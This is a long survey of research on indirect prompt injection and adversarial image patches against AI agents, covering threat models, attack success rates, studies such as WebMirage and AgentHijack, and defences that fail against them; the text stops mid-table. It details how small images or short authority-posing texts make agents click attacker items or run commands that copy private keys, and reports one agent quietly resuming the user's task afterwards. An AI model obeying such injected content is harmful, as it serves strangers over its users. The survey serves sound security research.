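# How Little Inserted Text or Imagery Can Redirect AI Agents That Read Untrusted Documents

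## How agents read untrusted content, and two ways to measure a small attack

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads input, outputs a request for an action such as opening a web page or sending an email, reads the result, and repeats until the task is done. Much of what it reads is untrusted content, meaning text or imagery that neither its user nor its developer wrote or checked. A stranger who can add to or change that content can sometimes make the agent follow the stranger's instructions instead of the user's. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

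Older research on image recognition deals with a problem that looks similar. An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image whose pixels an attacker has computed to change a model's output. Researchers have measured how small a patch can be and built defences with mathematical proofs that cover patches up to a stated size. Agent developers rely mostly on measures that lower the failure rate in tests. Whether the older results can help them depends on how an agent takes in what it reads and on what counts as a small attack.

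### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page about the town swimming pool. The developer has already written a system prompt, standing instructions that describe the agent's job and list its tools. Software joins the system prompt to the user's request and splits the combined text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.

The model only writes a structured request to open the page, and other code carries it out, according to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models. Here the request names a page-fetching tool and the address of the pool's website. The agent's software parses the request, the tool downloads the page, and the software adds the page's text to the conversation. The model then runs again on the whole conversation and writes the summary. If the user had also asked the agent to email the summary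 to a friend, the model would have written a second request, for the email tool, with the pool's page already in the model's input.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, acts on the output and feeds the result into the next prompt. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's account of its coding agent, a single turn may involve hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt grows as the conversation does. A sentence returned by the third call can still be in the prompt at the thirtieth, unless the software has removed it.

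The stranger's content reaches the agent in the tool's result. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes the developer's and user's prompts as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and documents from a connected database as something in between. Even one page may have several authors. The pool's website could carry text from the council that runs it, a notice from a swimming club and a comment from a visitor, and the tool returns all of it together.

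People already put instructions for AI models in web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for such instructions and confirmed 12,075 of them, on 9,676 pages. Site operators had placed about 81%, outside contributors such as people posting job advertisements 18%, and commenters under 2%. In a slightly larger collection, about 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that a browser does not display to users. Many had a defensive purpose, such as protecting a site's data from AI systems. The count is a minimum, because the search used a list of known phrases and would have missed instructions worded differently.

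### Why instructions and data share one stream

A model should obey the developer's rules, the user's request and the visitor's comment to very different degrees. But it receives all three as a single sequence of tokens and processes them with the same layers, as Gupta and Tembey explain in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026). Developers usually put separators between the parts, but these are more tokens in the same sequence. Wang and colleagues point out that separators do not isolate the parts, so untrusted text can still imitate trusted text.

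Suppose a developer tells a recruiter's screening model to judge whether a CV meets the requirements, and a candidate hides a sentence in the CV that tells the model to approve the application. David C gives this example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. SQL injection is an older attack in which a visitor types something into a web form and the database behind the form runs it as a command. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have so complete a remedy, because a language model predicts the next token from all the tokens before it and enforces no distinction between instructions and data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against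 Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, whereas English has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they occur.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) makes a stronger version of this claim. It offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data the same way and enforce no separation between them. The proof has three parts: such a model cannot reliably recover where a piece of text came from, untrusted text enters the computation that steers the model's behaviour, and finite training cannot cover the endless ways of wording one instruction.

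The result depends on the architecture, which developers can choose. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) describes experimental models that receive each input in a separate stream. Without any security training, they resisted injected instructions better than single-stream versions did. The tests used small models, of four and seven billion parameters, so we don't yet know how well the idea scales. Even if attacks are not perfectly preventable, agents could fail at almost any rate, so the actual rate has to be measured.

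### Where the two research lines began

Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and an image classifier labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added a printed sticker to the table and photographed it again, the classifier labelled the picture "toaster" with 99% confidence. Most earlier attacks had changed every pixel of one particular image by an amount too slight to see. The sticker was plainly visible, but it left the rest of the scene unchanged and worked in scenes its makers had not seen in advance. They suspected that classifiers learn to pick out the most salient object, because a training photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, and that the patch was more salient than any real object. An ordinary picture of a toaster was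 much less effective. The team had computed the patch using the same classifiers it fooled. Against a phone app whose workings they had not seen, it had some effect, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the image.

Prompt injection began with users typing text that overrode a chatbot developer's instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) examined attacks by someone other than the user. In one case, a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser let Bing Chat read and summarise whatever page the user had open, and instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. The attacker needed only the ability to edit something the model would later read, not access to the model or the user's computer. The paper showed that such attacks were possible and observed that they require less technical skill than most earlier attacks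 on machine learning, but it did not try to estimate how often they would work.

A patch's pixels are computed and generally mean nothing to a person, while an injected sentence can be ordinary language that affects the model through its meaning. Both kinds of attack could reach agents that look at screenshots. These agents run on vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. An image region shown to such a model might contain computed pixels or readable words.

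### Threat models, success rates and proofs

Any result about attacks depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker controls, knows and wants. In Gupta and Tembey's experiments, for example, the attacker writes the external text but cannot change the user's task, the system prompt or the model's weights. The corruption budget is the most a study lets the attacker control, which might be one image region, one passage or one source.

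Patch research states its budgets precisely. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, let the attacker rewrite every pixel inside one connected region, anywhere on the image, up to a size the defender knows. Let x be the original image, x″ any other image, and p a grid with ones inside the region and zeros outside. The attacker can then produce any image of the form

x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ x″

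where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Outside the region the original survives, and inside it anything goes.

The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as what they control. White-box access means having the model's weights and code while preparing the attack, as when someone downloads an open model and computes a patch against it. With black-box access, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most send inputs and see the answers, like any customer of a commercial chatbot. White-box access is a strong assumption, but it is useful mainly because, as NIST explains, it tests a system against the worst case.

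An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. If a filter looks for certain phrases, this attacker uses different ones. Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than standard ones. In NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, US government testers attacked an agent running on a Claude model from October 2024. The strongest standard attack worked 11% of the time. A team then developed attacks for that same, unchanged model, and the best of them worked 81% of the time on tasks the team had set aside during development.

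Both figures are attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under a criterion the study states. Studies use different criteria, which matters when comparing their rates. NIST counted a success when the agent completed the attacker's task. Gupta and Tembey counted one when the model's response materially followed the injected instruction, but not when it merely quoted or refused the instruction. They also insist on separating the presence of an injection from its success, because a model can read an injected instruction without following it. In the web survey, Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models instructions found on real pages. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to about 1% or less when the input kept the page's structure.

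Defences are either mitigations or certified defences. A mitigation, such as a filter that stops nine out of ten known attacks, lowers the attack success rate in tests without proving any limit on it. A certified defence has a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result on certain inputs. For a given photograph, the proof might establish that no single patch covering up to 3% of the image can change the label, wherever the patch sits and whatever it shows. In the notation above, the defended model gives the correct label for every permitted x′. The proof covers attacks within the limit that no one has invented yet, but it does not cover larger patches.

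Such a proof holds only for certain inputs. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the classifier's answer is correct and the proof holds. If a classifier labels 80 of 100 photographs correctly and the proof holds for 50 of them, its certified robust accuracy is 50%. The other 30 correctly labeled photographs may or may not withstand an attack.

Defences also have drawbacks when nobody is attacking. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that a defence blocks or flags, such as a genuine invoice that an email filter holds back. Some defences abstain, meaning they decline to act or answer and usually pass the decision to a person. Asking the user before every payment makes an agent safer but slower.

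### What "small" can mean

Patch researchers usually measure size in pixels. For agents there are at least five measures in play.

| Measure | Example of a small attack |
|---|---|
| Share of pixels | A square covering 3% of a photograph |
| Number of words | One sentence of 20 words |
| Share of a document | That sentence in a 2,000-word article (1%), though in a 40-word review it would be half the text |
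| Number of corrupted sources | One altered page among ten search results |
| Number of attempts | One email to the agent, where a persistent attacker might send a thousand |

An attack can be small by one measure and large by the other. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 3% of the area is a square about 250 pixels wide, which has room for a short paragraph in ordinary type. That is quite a long text by the standards of prompt injection. Counting sources has a similar weakness, because a single document can be any length. NIST cites research in which one document, planted in the database an AI system consults, was enough to serve several different goals of the attacker.

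The number of attempts is the easiest measure to overlook, because a success rate usually describes a single try. If an attack works 1% of the time and each try is independent, a hundred tries give a 63% chance of at least one success. When NIST repeated five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every task had carried the same independent 57% chance, 25 tries would have made success practically certain. The attacks must therefore have failed repeatedly on some tasks and succeeded easily on others, a difference the average doesn't show. Still, NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest with more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, in which at least one attack succeeded against each model.

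A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, and its test set records which label is right. An agent takes a series of actions, each of which can change what it reads next, and often more than one course of action would have served the user. Findings about small patches may therefore not apply to agents, and two questions need separate answers. Does the size of inserted content, on any of these measures, predict how often an agent will follow it? And if a designer can limit that size, does the limit guarantee anything about what the agent will do?

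## Small image regions, from misclassified photographs to redirected agents

Experiments in 2017 and 2018 established that larger patches fool image classifiers more often, and that a surprisingly small one can be enough. The classifiers tested are long out of date, but the experiments are still the baseline for the agent studies, which borrow many of their methods.

### What patches did to classifiers

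Brown and colleagues pasted their patches into photographs at random places and counted how often the classifier gave the label the attacker wanted. They tested each patch size on 400 photographs, and larger patches succeeded more often. According to the summary of these results in *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018), a patch made with white-box access had to cover about 10% of the image to work about 90% of the time. A patch disguised as a tie-dye peace sign had to cover about 35%.

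Other attacks changed far less of the image. Karmon and colleagues cite an experiment on 32-by-32-pixel images in which changing a single pixel (0.1% of the image) could produce a wrong label for about 70% of the pictures. This was an easier task because the pixel only had to work in one known picture and any wrong label counted. When the experimenters required a particular wrong label, the share fell to between 20% and 30%. The toaster patch had to produce the label "toaster" in pictures its makers had never seen, wherever it was placed. Even for classifiers, the smallest patch that works depends on what the attacker wants and how much they know about the scene.

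To test how small a patch could be, Karmon and colleagues used a square of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of the image, and put it near a corner so that it would not cover the main object. In their first test, they made a separate patch for each picture and position, and the classifier gave the label they had chosen in 91% of cases. Those patches used pixel values more extreme than an ordinary image can hold, so the result shows the network's sensitivity more than it demonstrates a practical attack. When the researchers moved a patch by one pixel, the classifier went back to the original label with high confidence.

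Patches prepared on many pictures and positions were more reliable. On 100 new photographs, the version with extreme pixel values produced the chosen label 89% of the time, and a version with ordinary values did so 74% of the time. When the researchers slid the extreme version across a picture, the classifier gave the chosen label with at least 90% confidence at an average of 83% of the positions.

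Every patch covered 2% of the pixels, but the results behind these averages ranged from almost no success to almost certain success, depending on the label and the kind of photograph. With ordinary pixel values, a "baseball" patch worked on nearly every kind of photograph. With a "volcano" patch, the classifier's average confidence in "volcano" stayed below 50% for every kind. On photographs of academic gowns, average confidence in the attacker's label never exceeded 18% with any patch.

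### Why a small region can decide the label

Roughly speaking, a classifier measures how strongly each part of a picture suggests each label, combines the results into one score per label and picks the highest. Suppose a photograph has forty equal parts, each of which adds one point to the score for "banana". If a patch covering just one part adds fifty points to "toaster", the classifier will pick "toaster". Real objects seldom produce such extreme responses, but the scoring method allows them, and an attacker with access to the network can search for pixels that produce them.

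This fits Brown and colleagues' suggestion that the patch is more salient to the network than any real object, but Karmon and colleagues found evidence against that explanation. For 2,800 patched photographs, they computed which pixels would have to change for the classifier to drop the wrong label or return to the right one. If the patch dominated the network's response, most of the change should have fallen on the patch. But the square with the strongest changes overlapped the patch in at most 5.4% of cases on any measure, and in fewer than 1% on most measures.

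One weakness of the test is that it finds the easiest way to repair the label, and strengthening the real object may be easier than weakening the patch even when the patch caused the error. Still, the result suggests that tracing which pixels the output depended on may fail to locate a patch. Defences that mask every possible position in turn avoid this problem.

An agent requests an action by generating many tokens, and the software carries out the request only if it is in the right format. A patch meant to produce a whole command must therefore cause the model to output dozens of correct tokens in a row. If each of 50 tokens matched the attacker's target 99% of the time, independently of the others, the complete command would appear only about 60% of the time.

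### The first attacks on agents through one picture

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on VisualWebArena, a research environment with a classified-ads site, a forum and a shop. Its main results concern GPT-4V and GPT-4o, OpenAI models that have since been superseded. The attacker was an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, who could alter the picture on one listing. That picture took up less than 5% of the page's pixels. It had to look unchanged to a person, so the attacker could alter each pixel only slightly, whereas Brown and colleagues' patch could contain anything.

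An attack succeeded when the agent reached the attacker's goal, such as putting the seller's item in the basket or giving the user a false description of it. The researchers wrote 200 such tasks, based on errands that an agent could complete when not under attack. They started the agent on the page with the altered picture, so the success rates leave out cases in which the agent would not have reached that page.

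Many agents at the time used a second, smaller model to caption each picture and passed the captions to the main model as text. Wu and colleagues gave the attacker white-box access to the captioning model but not to the main one. The attack succeeded 67% of the time with GPT-4V as the main model and 31% with GPT-4o. The picture was equally small in both cases, so the difference came from the model. Wu and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to give less weight to instructions in untrusted input. An attacker who could add text to the listing but left the picture unchanged succeeded 40% of the time against GPT-4o.

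To find out where attacks fail, the researchers calculated, for each link between two components, the success rate the attack would have if every later component did what the attacker wanted. The rate was 92% for the link from the captioning model to GPT-4o, because 92% of the captions contained the attacker's text. It was 31% for the link from GPT-4o to the browser, so GPT-4o did not act on about two thirds of the attacker's captions.

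The same analysis showed that an extra component can make attacks less or more successful. One agent had an evaluator, an extra model call that reviews a finished attempt and can trigger another. Attack success fell from 31% to 25% when the evaluator worked from a clean caption, but rose to 36% when the attacker's caption reached the evaluator too.

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) used no captioning model and attacked the main model directly. Their agents operated a Windows computer through screenshots and ran on Meta's open Llama 3.2 Vision models, to which the attacker had white-box access. The altered region was either part of a desktop background or the picture in a social media post. It covered about one-seventh of the screenshot, much more than in the earlier study. One attack aimed to overload the computer's memory and another to open a pornographic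 website. An attempt counted as a success only if the model's output exactly matched the attacker's entire program.

By that criterion, patches prepared on a range of screens and user requests succeeded 100% of the time on new screens and new requests when the model always chose its most likely token. When the model sampled from its own probabilities, as many deployed models do, they succeeded between 75% and 90% of the time. The rate fell when the agent had first worked through several steps by itself to reach the page, with a record of those steps added to the model's input. On new screens, it was then 67% for the memory attack and 42% for the website attack, even when the model always chose its most likely token.

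Requiring an exact match is strict, but it tests only what the model wrote. Aichberger and colleagues assumed that the agent's software would run the program as written.

### From the model's output to the agent's action

*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) tested that assumption with agents built on five open models of four to nine billion parameters. The user made a harmless request, such as saving a note of the computer's Python version. During the task, the agent visited a web page with an altered image of 700 by 500 pixels. The image was meant to make the agent open a terminal and type a command that would, for example, copy a private key, change a settings file or stop a service. Combining fifteen such goals with two web pages and four harmless requests gave 120 cases for each model and 600 in all. The attacker had white-box access and computed each altered image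 on the model it would attack.

The researchers counted success at three stages. In 84.5% of cases the attacker's complete command appeared in the model's output. In 47.0% the agent's software recognised the output as the intended action. In 20.3% the computer's files, settings or services ended up changed as the attacker wanted. If each count is a part of the one before it, the last figure is a product:

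20.3% = 84.5% × 55.6% × 43.3%

The second factor is the share of commands that became actions, and the third is the share of those actions that took effect. Studies that stop at the model's output measure only the first factor.

The five models differed greatly at the later stages.

| Model | Command in the output | Recognised as the action | Computer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
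| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

UI-TARS produced the attacker's command every time but never carried it out, so it was the most vulnerable of the five models by output and the least vulnerable by effect. Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 complete successes, and without it the overall success rate would be about 11%.

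Most of the failed attacks failed by accident, not because of a safeguard. Aguvis often produced explanations or broken fragments that the software could not use, and EvoCUA tended to keep inspecting the page without acting. UI-TARS clicked in the wrong places, and the two Qwen models sometimes returned to the user's task. A more dependable agent might carry out more of the attacker's commands, but this guess calls for caution because the larger Qwen model was harder to hijack than the smaller one.

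The choice of harmless requests affects the figures, because all four already required a terminal and the attacker's command was therefore less out of place than it would have been in a task such as booking a hotel. In places, Liu and colleagues describe the output count as an offline test. If that is right, part of the first drop came from moving from a saved screenshot to a live browser, which crops, compresses and redraws the page, rather than from the software that reads the model's output.

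When an attack did work, it could be hard to notice. In one run, the agent opened a terminal, copied a file to the attacker's folder, and then went back to installing the program the user had asked for. A user who checked only whether the program was installed would have found nothing wrong.

A month later, *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) presented WebMirage, an attack designed from the start to change the action the browser executes. In the agents studied, the items on a web page are labeled, and the model answers with the label of the item to click. The attacker controlled one picture, such as a product photograph, but could not change the page's code, its text or the user's request. The attack succeeded if the browser clicked the attacker's chosen item when the agent had clicked a different one without the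 attack. The tests covered 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a test site. On the public sites, the researchers swapped the picture inside their own browser, so nothing reached the sites.

Han and colleagues first ran the same test on three earlier attacks. The strongest, called Chameleon, averaged 17.4% across four agent set-ups. Wu and colleagues' image attack scored between 9% and 16%, and an injected-text attack between 5% and 10%. These rates may be somewhat too low because Han and colleagues had to adapt all three attacks to a new goal, and researchers have little incentive to get the best results from older methods they are comparing with their own.

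WebMirage's success rate averaged 91.9% on page layouts that the researchers had also used to prepare the pictures, ranging from 85.4% to 96.2% across the four set-ups. On new layouts, with other products alongside or the picture in a different place, the rate was 83% to 95% on shopping, accommodation and tutoring sites, and 61% to 75% on a home-services site. Agents that clicked usually went on to complete a purchase or booking. In one set-up, the agent clicked the attacker's item in 90.0% of tasks and completed the transaction in 86.9%. Pop-ups, login screens and pages that did not load caused nine out of ten of the failures between click and transaction.

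So an attack can keep much of its effect between the model's output and the agent's action. WebMirage had an easier goal than AgentHijack because the agent was already going to choose a product, and the attack only had to change which one. The AgentHijack patches had to add a step unrelated to the user's request, and every character of the command had to be right.

The older research is least useful as a guide here. A classifier's output is the whole result, so the success rate on outputs fully measures an attack's success. With an agent, that rate is at most an upper limit on what that one attack can achieve. A low rate of executed actions doesn't prove that an agent is safe, either. Judged only by the three earlier attacks, for example, the agents in the WebMirage study would have looked fairly robust.

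### How much of the screen is enough

In an experiment much like the earlier tests of patch size, Han and colleagues also built pages with four product pictures of equal size, one of them the attacker's, and varied how much of the screenshot the attacker's picture filled. Averaged over five models, the attack succeeded 62.8% of the time when the picture covered 2% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 97.4% at 10%. The increase appeared in every model. Small thumbnails may also explain part of the weaker result on the home-services site.

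These numbers resemble those for classifiers, where about 10% of the image gave about 90% success. The resemblance is partly coincidental. Brown and colleagues' patch had to make its target label outscore every other label on a long list, while Han and colleagues' picture had to be chosen over three other products. But the patch could contain any pixels, and the product picture could differ only slightly from an ordinary photograph. When Han and colleagues halved the permitted change per pixel, average success on shopping tasks dropped from 93.8% to 73.2%. Limits on an image attack therefore have at least two parts, the area changed and the strength of the change.

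The picture's surroundings also matter. In a simplified test, Wu and colleagues showed a model four pictures on a blank background and asked it to pick the one that matched a description. They varied the resolution of the pictures and of the whole screenshot.

| Picture and screenshot resolution | Attack success without other text | With text describing the original picture |
|---|---|---|
| 128 in 2,048 | 29% | 13% |
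| 256 in 2,048 | 40% | 33% |
| 128 in 512 | 45% | 22% |
| 256 in 512 | 55% | 38% |

Without other text, the attack succeeded more often when the picture filled more of the screenshot. Adding an accurate description of the original picture weakened the attack at every size, and success no longer always rose with the picture's share. With the description, a 256-pixel picture in the large screenshot did better than a 128-pixel picture in the small one, although it filled a smaller share. The number of pixels in the picture seems to have mattered as well as the share.

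The finding that a small patch can be enough clearly carries over from image classifiers to agents. Wu and colleagues needed less than 5% of the page, and Han and colleagues succeeded more than half the time with 2%. A larger region helps a given attack on a given model, but size is a poor guide to success across models and attacks. The same AgentHijack region changed the computer in 55.8% of cases with one model and in none with another. Liu and colleagues give that region's size in pixels but not the screen's resolution, so it cannot be converted to a percentage of the screen.

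### Why moving the image ruined one attack and barely affected another

Liu and colleagues tested whether a patch still worked when moved from the position they had prepared it for. At the original position, the attacker's command appeared in the model's output in 11 of 12 trials. At eight positions around it, with 12 trials each, the command appeared in none of the 96. This control counted outputs, not executed actions, so the shifted patches failed at the first stage, which is getting the model to output the command. Patches of random pixels did not reliably produce the command either, and ordinary pictures of the same size never did.

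Han and colleagues also tested their picture in different positions on shopping pages with four suitable products. When the neighbouring pictures stayed the same, average success fell from 96.8% with no change of position to 85.6% with three changes. Average success was 80.0% when the neighbouring pictures changed as well.

The difference arises mainly because Liu and colleagues prepared each patch for one fixed place on a known page, while Han and colleagues prepared theirs for several places and many possible neighbours. LaVAN had shown the same contrast in a classifier eight years earlier. Patches made for one position failed after a one-pixel shift, while those made for many positions worked almost anywhere.

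Aichberger and colleagues found something similar for changes elsewhere on the screen. When the model chose its most likely tokens, patches made for a single screenshot scored 0% on every new screenshot, while patches made for a range of screenshots scored 100%. In those tests the patch stayed at the centre of the desktop background or in the first post of the feed, and only the icons or posts around it changed. How sensitive an attack is to position or surroundings therefore depends heavily on how the attacker prepares the image.

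The type of agent probably mattered too. WebMirage's picture always belonged to a labeled item and could move only between places for similar items. Han and colleagues left out agents that act by giving screen coordinates. No one has shown that a picture can move freely around the screen and still make an agent type a long command.

An unpredictable page layout therefore gives less protection than the AgentHijack control suggests. It would stop an attacker who had prepared for only one layout, but judging by Han and colleagues' figures, an attacker who expected the layout to vary would be only a little less successful.

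### Defences that looked for something else

Han and colleagues tested the WebMirage attack against three existing defences for web agents. The first, which looks for injected instructions in the page's text, reduced attack success from 91.9% to 86.5%. The second, which compares captions of the page's pictures with the agent's own interpretation of them, only lowered it to 90.5%. The third, which rates the risk of each action before the agent takes it, made no difference. These defences had little to detect, because the attack added no text to the page and did not work through captions, and clicking on a product is what a shopping agent is supposed to do.

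A caption check had done much better against the attack it was designed for. Wu and colleagues had the main model describe each picture separately and trusted that description over the supplied caption, which cut the attack's success almost to zero. The check required many extra calls to the model, because each picture needed its own call and 70% of the pages had more than ten pictures. They also noted that an attacker could target the check itself, and estimated that the attack's success rate could then be as high as 38%.

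Measures aimed more directly at WebMirage reduced its success but also made the agent much worse at its ordinary tasks. Adding strong random noise to every product picture lowered the attack's success rate to 45.7%, and the agent then completed only 58.5% of its tasks when there was no attack. Giving the items on the page fresh random labels at each step cut attack success on shopping tasks from 93.8% to 11.7%, and cut correct choices on clean pages from 100% to 15.9%. Han and colleagues suggest that developers might train models to cope with random labels, but nobody knows whether the labels would still protect a model trained that way.

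### What the attacker has to know about the model

The highest success rates in these studies all required white-box access to at least one model inside the agent. That access is realistic for agents built on open models, but the companies behind the leading commercial agents keep their models' weights secret. The studies could therefore run white-box attacks only on open main models, and several of the open models in the WebMirage study date from 2023 or 2024.

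Without access to the target model, an attacker can compute an image on another model and hope that it works on the target. Wu and colleagues tried this against GPT-4o, using publicly available models to prepare the images. The attack reached its goal 19% of the time when GPT-4o wrote its own captions and 10% when it had no captions. WebMirage images remained mostly effective on close relatives of the model they were computed on, such as a newer version, with success rates between 81.2% and 93.5%, but the rates fell to between 4.5% and 23.8% on models from other families.

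A patch can fail even on a model closely related to the ones it was made for. Aichberger and colleagues made one patch for three Llama models, and it worked on all three. It failed on a fourth model from the same series that they had left out, although that model had the same number of parameters as one of the three. They expected better methods to improve on this, but it still limits an attacker who does not know which model an agent uses. The limit matters less if many agents run on a few popular open models.

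Attackers can also query the target repeatedly and learn from its answers. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes patches made this way, without access to the weights of any vision-language model. It judges success by the text the models wrote, which, given the AgentHijack results, is only weak evidence about what an agent would do.

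*Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) describes a black-box attack that works without computed pixels. It places ordinary, harmless-looking icons on a screenshot to draw a model away from the element it should click. The researchers tested 19 models from eight families. On the most resistant models, chosen icons worked 3.5 to 6.9 times as often as icons added at random. The results of two versions of the attack differed by only about one percentage point on every model tested with both, and the researchers concluded that the weakness is not specific to any one model. They measured where a model pointed on the screen, so some of the effect could disappear before an agent acts.

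Icons transfer between models more readily than computed patches do, probably because an icon works through its meaning, as do a pop-up with readable text and an injected sentence. Models from different developers have learned much the same meanings. A computed patch depends on numerical details of one network, which other networks may not share.

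## Short pieces of text, and what predicts their effect better than length

Unlike a computed patch, inserted text works through its meaning, and any model trained to follow written instructions can read it. This difference affects which models an attack works on and how much its size matters.

### An instruction that any model can read

Most research on prompt injection relies on the meaning of the inserted text. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 23 used text that people designed by hand or that worked through its meaning. The other 14 used algorithms to search for effective text, which is closer to how researchers make patches.

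*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on four jobs in which a model reads one long document: reviewing a scientific paper, screening a CV, reviewing a code change and summarising an email thread. Each job had 100 generated documents, to which the attacker added text to get a particular result, such as a rating of 8 or 9 out of 9 for the paper. The most effective plain-language text was a message posing as someone in authority. Against Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, it succeeded every time with papers and CVs, 87% of the time with code and 70% with email. Optimising the text for each document, with access to the model's weights, raised the last two figures only modestly, to 92% and 81%, whereas patch attacks depend heavily on that access.

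The plain-language message was not tailored to any particular model, but it worked on all eight models in the main test, which came from six developers. It succeeded at least 68% of the time for every model and job. On GPT-5.6, a more recent OpenAI model, it averaged 61% over the four jobs, compared with 8% with no attack. The WebMirage pictures mostly failed on models from other families. Tests on generated documents may overstate the attack's success. On real CVs, the same message succeeded against Llama only 42% of the time, although it reached 100% on real papers, emails and code changes.

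Exact wording seems to matter less than exact pixels do. *GitInject* (2026) tested an agent, built on a Claude model, that handles proposed changes to a software project. Another model rewrote each of two injected texts in ten ways while keeping the attacker's goal. All 20 rewrites worked in a configuration file, and all 20 failed in the description of a proposed change. Some image patches, by contrast, fail after a one-pixel shift. The *GitInject* test covered only one model and ran each rewrite once.

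A model can also read an instruction and not follow it. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave several agents the same injected text, a standard message pretending to come from the user. In tasks with tools such as email and banking, an agent running on GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal 43.6% of the time, and one running on GPT-5.4 did so 0.3% of the time. Agents running on GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. But a low rate for a well-known text doesn't mean other texts will fail. Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against GPT-4o and then tried its text on GPT-5.4 without further training. The text succeeded in 33.3% of 30 test cases, whereas three standard texts failed every time, even when inserted in the same places.

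GPT-5.6 therefore looks quite vulnerable in one study and almost immune in the other. The attackers' goals probably explain much of the gap. Liu, Jia and colleagues mostly asked the model for a more favourable verdict in a judgement it was already making. Guo and colleagues asked for a separate and often plainly harmful action, such as transferring money. The two studies also used different texts, so the comparison can't confirm that the goals made the difference.

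These mechanisms suggest that size matters differently for image patches and text. A patch has to affect the model strongly enough to outweigh the rest of the picture, and a larger patch has more pixels to do it with. Text only has to be long enough to state a request, and extra words should help only if they make the request more convincing. The evidence for this is mostly indirect.

### What the studies of length have measured

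Injected texts in experiments are often very short. For the paper-review job, Liu, Jia and colleagues used texts of 11 to 131 words. The table shows the share of reviews with the rating the attacker wanted.

| Injected text | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 words, a bare instruction | 100% | 48% | 59% |
| 20 words, the same instruction with an attempt to cancel the original task | 100% | 56% | 60% |
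| 131 words, a message posing as someone in authority | 100% | 82% | 79% |

Without an attack, the three models gave such a rating to at most 3% of the papers, so the 11-word instruction changed about half of GPT-4o's reviews. The instruction would make up little more than 0.1% of a 10,000-token paper, a far smaller share than any of the image patches covered.

The longest text did best on the two OpenAI models, but it also contained things that the shorter ones lacked, such as a claim of authority and reasons to comply, so the table can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) varied the framing of a request while keeping the attacker's goal and target the same. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024, followed a neutral version in 5 of 20 trials, a version posing as an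 authority in 12, and a version that assigned the model a new role in 15. None of the differences from the authority version was statistically significant, so these figures are only suggestive.

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of the injected text's length, partly because any words added to lengthen an instruction also add meaning. *Red Teaming the Mind of the Machine* (2025), one of two studies that come fairly close, grouped attack prompts by length and found the highest success rate, 80.3%, between 101 and 150 tokens, with a slight dip above that. Attackers typed those prompts directly rather than planting them in a document, and prompts of different lengths also differed in other ways, so the study shows only a correlation between length and success.

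*Divide and Inject* (2026) varied the filler in one kind of attack on agents from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Average success was highest at 8,000 tokens and did not rise steadily with length. The effect also varied with the environment and the attacker's goal. This is closer to a controlled test, but it measures the effect of padding and does not show how few words an attacker needs.

### Longer documents around the same text

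More is known about the length of the document that surrounds an injection. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, built a set of matched documents, LC-Inj-SQuAD, from short encyclopedia passages, each paired with a question it answered. For 694 of the passages, they had a language model write additional text on the same topic before and after the sentence containing the answer. The expanded documents averaged 4,032 words, compared with 100 to 300 words in earlier tests of this kind. They then added five types of injection to both versions and counted how often the target model produced what the attacker wanted instead of answering the question.

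| Model, with no defence | Short passage | Long document |
|---|---|---|
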